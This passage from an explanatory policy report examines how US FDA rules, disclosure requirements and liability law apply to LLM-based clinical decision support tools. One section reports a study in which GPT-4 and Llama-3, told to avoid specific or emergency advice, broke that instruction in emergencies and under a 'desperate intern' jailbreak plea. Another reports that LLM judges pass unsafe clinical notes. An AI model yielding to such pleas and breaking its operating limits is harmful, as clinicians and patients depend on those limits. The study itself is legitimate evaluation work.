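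Another way is to match the patient's data to a guideline's criteria, as in the apixaban dose table, so that the physician can spot an error without opening anything. The closest trial evidence comes from a different task, matching cancer patients to the entry criteria of clinical trials. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomized study in which people working with AI were as accurate as people who reviewed charts by hand, and much faster. Treatment decisions are harder because many have no complete list of criteria, but the result suggests that this kind of check can save time without losing accuracy where criteria exist.

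For decisions without a fixed rule, the tool can show what its recommendation depends on. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that lists the possible treatments, the conditions for each and the missing facts that could change the plan. For an oxygen-dependent 68-year-old whose lung cancer seemed to have returned, the system ranked cautious radiotherapy first, with palliative care as the fallback. It also listed what was still unknown, including whether a biopsy would confirm the recurrence and whether the patient's lungs could tolerate treatment. A physician can check these points against the chart without knowing how the model produced its ranking. For the 70-year-old man with six weeks of fever, a similar display might show that blood cultures are missing and that a positive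 result would rule out starting steroids.

Wang and colleagues had 250 physicians in China each write treatment plans for nine cases, three without help, three with retrieved reference material and three with the system. They scored each plan by how many of an expert panel's requirements it met.

| Help the physician received | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 53.4 |
| Retrieved references | 61.1 |
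| The system's options, conditions and missing facts | 66.3 |

The gains were largest for naming alternative treatments and the conditions under which each would apply. The comparison with retrieved references is more useful because both drew on the same documents, so the 5-point difference is probably due to how the system used and presented them. However, plans earned points for mentioning conditions, which the system was designed to list, and some of the researchers work for a company that helped develop it. The system's own plans also scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who used it, so here too physicians left out much of what the tool offered.

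Finally, a tool can state how uncertain it is, but the evidence for this design is less encouraging. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI that outperformed most of them. On average, the AI did not improve their performance because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and uncertain advice from the AI made the radiologists perform worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, therefore proposes showing AI advice only when the clinician is unsure. Bokov and colleagues mention that the software could instead give no answer when its confidence is low. Either approach depends on a reliable estimate of the software's confidence.

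## Do language-model tools qualify for the exemption, and what else could the rules rest on?

FDA staff have said only that LLM software may meet Criterion 4, so each developer has to apply the agency's recommendations to its own product. The results are very different for a general chatbot and a tool restricted to guidelines. The chatbot answers questions on any subject, mostly from what it learned in training, and has no information about the patient except what the physician types in. The guideline tool answers only from a fixed list of guidelines and drug labels, quotes them beside its claims and reads certain fields from the patient's chart. Mayo Clinic Platform recently launched a product closer to the guideline tool. *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026) describes it as a chatbot, built on Mayo Clinic's own medical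 knowledge base, that clinicians can ask about diagnosis and care in more than 35 specialties.

### The FDA's recommendations applied to both tools

In the table, "on paper" means that the developer can supply the text the FDA asks for, but the physician would learn little from it about the recommendation in front of her. None of the FDA's examples involves either kind of tool, so these verdicts are interpretations of its guidance.

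| What the FDA recommends | General chatbot | Guideline tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the purpose, users and patients | On paper | Yes |
| Identify the inputs and their quality | On paper | Yes |
| Describe the general approach and the data | On paper | Yes for the guidelines, on paper for the model |
| Describe validation on such patients | No, across all its uses | Yes, if the developer has tested it |
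| Show the patient's data and flag gaps | On paper | Yes, if ordinary code does it |
| Show how the logic applied to the patient | On paper for fixed rules, no for rankings | Yes for fixed rules, no for rankings |
| Give access to the sources | On paper | Yes |

The developer of a guideline tool can label it for physicians who treat adults with atrial fibrillation and have the software decline other questions. A chatbot's maker could write the same label, but the chatbot would still answer questions about infants and cancer. The guideline tool's advantage shrinks as it gets broader, because a statement of purpose that covers 35 specialties gives the physician little more information than one that covers everything.

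The guideline tool can also require the patient's age, weight and creatinine, and withhold a dose recommendation if the creatinine is six months old. The chatbot has no required inputs. If the physician leaves out the creatinine, the chatbot may prompt for it or answer anyway. It can list missing facts, but it generates that list the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so the list may vary. Ordinary code that compares the chart with a list of required fields flags the same gap every time.

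Either developer can accurately explain in plain language that the model learned from a very large body of text and predicts one token after another, but that explanation applies equally to every answer the tool gives. The guideline tool's developer can also list the titles and dates of the guidelines, which is informative, but the model may still add details that the quoted passage doesn't contain.

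The developer of a narrow tool can validate it, for example by testing it on several hundred patients with atrial fibrillation and reporting separately on those over 80 with poor kidney function. A chatbot's maker can publish exam scores or results for a few conditions, but no set of studies covers every question clinicians might ask.

The hardest item to show is how the logic applied to the patient. For the apixaban dose, the guideline tool can set the patient's values beside the label's thresholds. A chatbot can write the same table, but the physician would have to check the thresholds herself. When the model ranks several anticoagulants, either tool can show only a rationale, which may not reflect how the model produced the ranking. The developer of the guideline tool could avoid this problem by listing the drugs that the guideline allows for the patient, with the conditions for each,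 and leaving the choice to the physician. She would then lose the ranking, which may be what she wanted most.

A guideline tool that applies fixed rules and doesn't rank the options has a good claim to the exemption. If its model ranks them, the FDA could object, as it did to the depression program, that the clinician can't find out why one treatment ranked above another. A general chatbot has a weak claim for almost any use. Neither tool qualifies for urgent decisions, so the developer also has to keep either one from advising on them.

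### Two models told to stay within the exemption

The simplest way to limit a chatbot is to instruct it. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether this works, using the versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 available in May 2024. Every conversation began with the same instruction, which described the model as a decision support tool in a physician's office that the FDA had not authorized. Under the instruction, the model could support a health professional's judgment but not replace or direct it, and giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

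The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care for a hypothetical patient. Next they described one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they tried a jailbreak, a message meant to get a model to break its rules, in which the user pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each scenario five times per model, so each percentage is based on 25 answers.

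| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the rules | Llama-3 answers that broke the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the "desperate intern" | 80% | 36% |

Although Llama-3 scored zero for preventive care, it began to give device-like advice in one of five family medicine answers and three of five psychiatry answers, then replaced the text with an apology.

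The study is good evidence that an instruction alone does not keep a model within the exemption. It is narrower than its title suggests, because the instruction never mentioned Criterion 4. The study tested whether the models kept to the limits on specific and urgent advice in the FDA's 2022 guidance, not whether they let anyone review the basis of their answers. The FDA has since relaxed its position on single recommendations, but it still regulates software for emergencies, so the emergency answers would count against a developer today. Both models are old, and a newer one may follow such an instruction better. A developer could also use separate software to detect emergencies and block the answer.

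Blocking has a drawback, because a clinician treating anaphylaxis is better off reading "give epinephrine" than a refusal. Weissman and colleagues describe all of the models' suggestions as clinically appropriate, although they list aspirin as Llama-3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or opioid overdose, and it can be dangerous in a stroke caused by bleeding.

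They conclude that regulators may need a new kind of authorization for general decision support, since the FDA normally authorizes a device for a specific use. Regulators could also assess the company instead of each product. They concede that nobody knows how best to establish the safety of software with such broad uses.

### Chatbots that nobody sells for medicine

Weissman and colleagues judged the models by what they wrote, but whether software is legally a device depends on what its maker intends it for. Naming a drug doesn't by itself make a chatbot a device. A company that sells a chatbot for general use and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice can argue that the product has no medical purpose. If that is right, the chatbot needs no exemption and the FDA's four recommendations don't apply to it, even if thousands of physicians consult it every day.

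This puts the heavier burden on the more careful developer. A company that builds a tool for physicians, restricts it to guidelines and tests it on patients has declared a medical purpose, so it must meet all four criteria or seek authorization. The maker of a general chatbot has to do neither, although a physician may use both products for the same question. The chatbot maker's case for avoiding these requirements is weaker if it advertises to physicians or sells hospitals a version connected to their records, because the FDA can treat either as evidence that it intends the product for medical use.

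In a JAMA Internal Medicine viewpoint described in Dattani's *From Software to Practitioner* (2025), physicians argued that general-purpose LLMs, as people use them in practice, probably already meet the definition of a medical device. Companies that make clinical products have meanwhile stayed at the edge of that definition. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers are concentrating on administrative work or on following up established guidelines until the FDA explains what it will require.

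### What the FDA has done so far

The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026. This doesn't mean the agency has rejected LLM tools, because a company that considers its product exempt has no reason to apply. The FDA keeps no list of such products for physicians to consult.

The most similar authorized products do different work. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports the clearance of software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The software marks abnormalities on X-rays and doesn't write treatment advice. Bayesian Health announced in May that its sepsis monitor had received 510(k) clearance, the first for a continuous AI monitor of this kind. Some tools that draft radiology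 reports have a breakthrough designation, which speeds up the FDA's review but does not authorize the product. The company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced one such designation in late November.

There is no clear sign of enforcement either. MedTech Dive's September article and the law firm Covington's August alert on generative AI mention no FDA action against an LLM decision tool for clinicians, though the agency can raise concerns with a company privately.

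The August discussion paper is the FDA's fullest statement on generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA proposes to assess each software function on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A tool that ranks anticoagulants would rank fairly high on the second scale, since the wrong drug or dose can lead to a stroke or a severe bleed. Neither scale directly measures whether the physician can review the basis of the tool's recommendation.

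The FDA suggests that developers of riskier functions could have to provide more evidence, but it doesn't say how much, or how the scales relate to the existing device classes. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the device is closely monitored afterwards. Makers of underlying models could voluntarily file confidential information about them with the FDA, which a device maker could cite in its application. This would help the FDA, but it wouldn't help physicians because they would never see the file.

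The paper does not settle which functions are devices, and Covington notes that formal policy could take years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came later.

Congress also requires a report every two years on the benefits and risks of exempt software. The FDA's latest, *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), draws on interviews with outside experts, published research, adverse event reports and public comments. It found more benefits than risks to patient safety across the five kinds of exempt software, which include billing systems and fitness apps as well as CDS. This general finding is weak evidence about LLM tools because the FDA searched for information only up to July 2024, and because makers of exempt software don't have to report adverse events, so harm from their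 products can easily go unrecorded. The next report is due in December 2026.

### Keeping the exemption and trusting clinicians

Industry groups and Senator Cassidy, who objected to the 2022 guidance, want the exemption to stay broad. In its October comments on the discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales but asked the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the statutory definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

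The best argument for this position is that clinicians with these tools often do better than clinicians without them, as the dermatologists with CORA did, even though they miss some of the tools' errors. Physicians also have licences, training and legal duties to their patients that software lacks. An exemption lets a hospital try a new tool without waiting for approval from a regulator that has not yet authorized any such product.

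The exemption's main drawback is that nobody outside the company has to measure how often the tool is wrong. Physicians often follow wrong advice, so patient safety depends largely on that error rate. If clinicians benefit from good tools, that is another reason to find out which ones are good.

### Treating LLM tools as devices

An LLM tool that can't satisfy Criterion 4 is a device under the statute if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Under Xu's strict reading of "basis", no clinical LLM tool would satisfy the criterion. But few people who think LLMs are devices want the FDA to review them as it reviews other devices. Weissman and colleagues suggest new forms of authorization, Xu proposes liability rules, and the viewpoint that Dattani describes proposes licences like those for clinicians. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions,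 told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not their makers market them for health.

Unlike the exemption, device review would give patients a regulator who examines the evidence before sale and a maker who must report harm afterwards. But device review suits products with a single defined use. The American Hospital Association has complained, according to 24x7 Magazine, that more than 96 percent of AI devices go through the 510(k) process, which limits how many uses a developer can seek at one time. An LLM tool for 35 specialties would need clearance for many uses, and its developer might have to return to the FDA when the underlying model changed.

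Clinicians would bear the main burden if strict review applied only to tools sold for medicine. Many developers would withdraw or delay their clinical tools, leaving physicians with general chatbots, which have no restricted sources or required inputs. To avoid this, regulators would have to cover general chatbots too, which would stretch a definition based on intended use.

Clearance also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the FDA can see how a device works. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, downloaded the public summaries of 1,105 AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and analyzed 519 of them for evidence on six principles from an international guideline on trustworthy AI in health care.

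| Principle | What counted as evidence | Summaries that had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Tests with noisy, missing or varied data | 57.6% |
| Universality | Validation at several sites or on outside data | 33.5% |
| Usability | Attention to how clinicians use the tool | 26.2% |
| Fairness | Results for different groups of patients | 25.0% |
| Traceability | Records of data, model versions or audits | 8.3% |
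| Explainability | Outputs that show what influenced the result | 3.5% |

Of the 519 summaries, 24.7 percent had no evidence on any principle, and none covered all six. Reporting did not clearly improve over the five years. Reporting may be worse overall, because Salih and colleagues excluded another 586 summaries in which they found no relevant evidence. Counting all 1,105 would raise the share with no evidence to about 65 percent and cut the share with evidence on explainability to under 2 percent.

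These figures cover only public summaries, and companies may have given more information to the FDA or to clinicians in the instructions for use. They still give reason to doubt that regulating a tool as a device would solve the problem of review. The FDA asks developers of exempt software to describe their data and validation to clinicians, while many public summaries of cleared devices don't show how the output can be explained or traced.

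Clearance is also weak evidence that a device benefits patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Only three had studies of outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

### Evidence and monitoring instead of review

The rules could instead rest on how well a tool performs, rather than on whether the clinician can review each recommendation. The FDA's interest in assessing generative devices by competency fits this approach, as does Evans and Ossorio's older argument that well-validated software may outperform established knowledge. Support is broad, but supporters don't always want the same thing. The American Medical Association has called for oversight in proportion to risk, while Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York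 University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring are still "looser than they should be".

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing open-ended text is hard. A surgical risk calculator predicts events that hospitals record anyway, so its developers could check it against the outcomes of 1.4 million patients. A paragraph of advice has no single correct version, so clinicians have to check it against the evidence. They can't check it all, because one vendor's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week.

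Developers increasingly use other LLMs as judges to fill the gap. Across eight designs, LLM judges were little better than chance at detecting when a fact had been removed from a clinical note. In a test on children's cases, judges asked for a simple verdict passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. High overall agreement with clinicians can hide such failures. If 5 notes in 100 are unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with clinicians 95 percent of the time but misses all 5 unsafe notes.

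Abou Mrad and colleagues want human assessors to test every important change to a tool on cases its developers never used, without knowing which system wrote each answer. Changes that could do more harm, affect more patients or be harder to reverse should require more evidence, and the developer should decide in advance what results would make it restore the old version.

The main cost is the labour. Suppose that a tool makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 answers, and that a reviewer reads a random sample and never misses one. The chance that the sample contains no error is:

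chance of seeing no error = (1 − error rate)^(number of answers read)

She would have to read about 3,000 answers to cut this chance to 5 percent. At three minutes each, that would take 150 hours of a physician's time for one group of patients and one version of the model.

No one has settled who should monitor these tools after sale. MedTech Dive found that hospitals and medical groups support monitoring but want manufacturers to do it, while device makers replied that models that don't change on their own may not need it. Paragon Health Institute, a policy research group, argues for monitoring only devices that are both unpredictable and risky, because hospitals and companies will not take part if it costs too much. That is sensible for cleared devices, but a scheme limited to devices would miss exempt LLM tools, which are often unpredictable and sometimes risky. The FDA could not replace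 Criterion 4 with a performance test on its own, because Congress wrote the criterion into the statute.

### Disclosure in health records

Some CDS already comes with federal disclosure duties, whether or not it is a device. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies electronic health record systems, and its rules for decision support took effect in stages from 2024. The guide *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists 31 items of information for predictive software, which include:

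- who developed it and who paid for it;
- its intended users, patients and role in decisions;
- known risks and uses to avoid;
- how the developer chose the training data and checked for unfairness;
- its validity in outside and local data, and how often the developer updates it.

The developer must also analyze the software's risks and take steps to reduce them. The rule goes further than the FDA's recommendations in some respects, because it is a binding condition of certification and covers performance after release. It also has large gaps. It applies to software that the developer supplies as part of the certified record system, not to a chatbot the physician opens in another window. The system need not show the information to anyone beyond "a limited set of identified users", who may be hospital administrators. For several items, including outside validation, the developer may state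 that no information is available.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing the AI disclosure requirements in a deregulatory package called HTI-5. The case for repeal is that developers spend time on documents that few clinicians read, and the case against it is that hospitals have few other standard sources for comparing products. These disclosures can help a hospital reject a poorly tested tool, but they do not show a physician why the tool ranked one drug first for her patient.

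### Shared oversight and a right to override

The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional society, is considering a wider definition of human oversight. Its *Proposed Policy Positions* proposes four safeguards: clinicians and patients help design the tool, an institution decides where to use it and on what evidence, a clinician checks the output, and someone monitors the tool and manages updates. The association also wants labels like those on drugs, with uses and warnings, and wants people to review the tool's explanations instead of relying on a second AI.

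AMIA reasons that a clinician has too little information in a single encounter to be the only safeguard. But it also treats clinician-mediated CDS as generally lower risk, which brings back part of the premise it criticizes. The main drawback is that institutions differ in their ability to test AI tools. A large academic hospital can staff a committee to do this, but a three-physician practice probably can't and may have to rely on the vendor.

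Senator Ed Markey's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, addresses employer pressure that may lead a physician to follow a recommendation she can see is wrong. It would require health care employers that use AI decision support to let professionals override it in a timely way, train them to do so and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. Employers could not punish a professional for a proper override. The Secretary of Labor could impose penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, and ten times that for repeat violations.

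The bill would protect the physician's freedom to decide, which is the last step of review, but it wouldn't give her more time or a better view of the tool's reasons. Its main drawback is that it would also protect physicians who override correct advice. It would restrict the sharing of override data about identifiable professionals, which would protect physicians from surveillance but make it harder to find those who accept every recommendation. Hospitals could still study the tool's overall results. The bill went to the Senate health committee in October 2025 and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

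### Who is liable when review fails

If the physician prescribes the wrong dose of apixaban on the tool's advice and the patient bleeds, Xu explains that under current US law the physician bears the primary malpractice liability for failing to check the advice. The developer may have a defence in the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs. It requires a manufacturer to warn the physician, not the patient, because the physician can weigh the risks for the individual. Criterion 4 rests on a similar idea, so a label that tells the physician to review every output can support both the exemption and the developer's defence.

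Xu argues that the doctrine fits LLMs badly. It assumes that the physician is better placed than the manufacturer to judge the product for her patient, but a developer can test thousands of answers for invented evidence while the physician sees one. In many states, it is also unclear whether software counts as a "product" under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. A hospital that adds its own instructions or documents to a tool may take on part of the responsibility. The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) describes liability as spread among clinicians, institutions and developers, under rules that are still changing.

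Physicians' groups object to carrying the legal risk. In 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, complained about a federal rule on discriminatory algorithms. "You, solely the clinician, are liable now," Law360 quoted him as saying. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups were asking the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. A rule that covered only devices would leave out exempt tools, where physicians face the greatest legal risk.

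Xu proposes to divide liability according to how much meaningful human review a tool really receives:

- When a tool only supports a clinician who reviews its output, she would remain mainly responsible.
- If she must approve the output but the model backed a dangerous error with fabricated evidence that she could not realistically have checked, the developer would share the liability.
- Tools that act with no meaningful review would expose the developer to strict liability.

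The intermediate level would include a safe harbor that partially protects developers who disclose their methods, build in safeguards, keep audit records and comply with regulation. In one of Xu's hypothetical cases, a triage chatbot formally belongs to that level, but clinicians had accepted 99 percent of its "low-risk" ratings over a year, so Xu would consider moving it to the strict-liability level.

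Under this scheme, a cardiologist who approved the wrong apixaban dose might still bear most of the blame, because she could easily have checked it. A physician who followed a confident but unfounded ranking of three diagnoses would have a better case against the developer. This matches responsibility to what each person could have checked, and it gives developers a reason to make more of their output checkable. The main difficulty is proof, because courts would have to decide, often years later, what a busy physician could realistically have verified. Without the log that Xu also proposes, neither the patient nor the physician could show what there was to review. Xu presents the scheme as untested.
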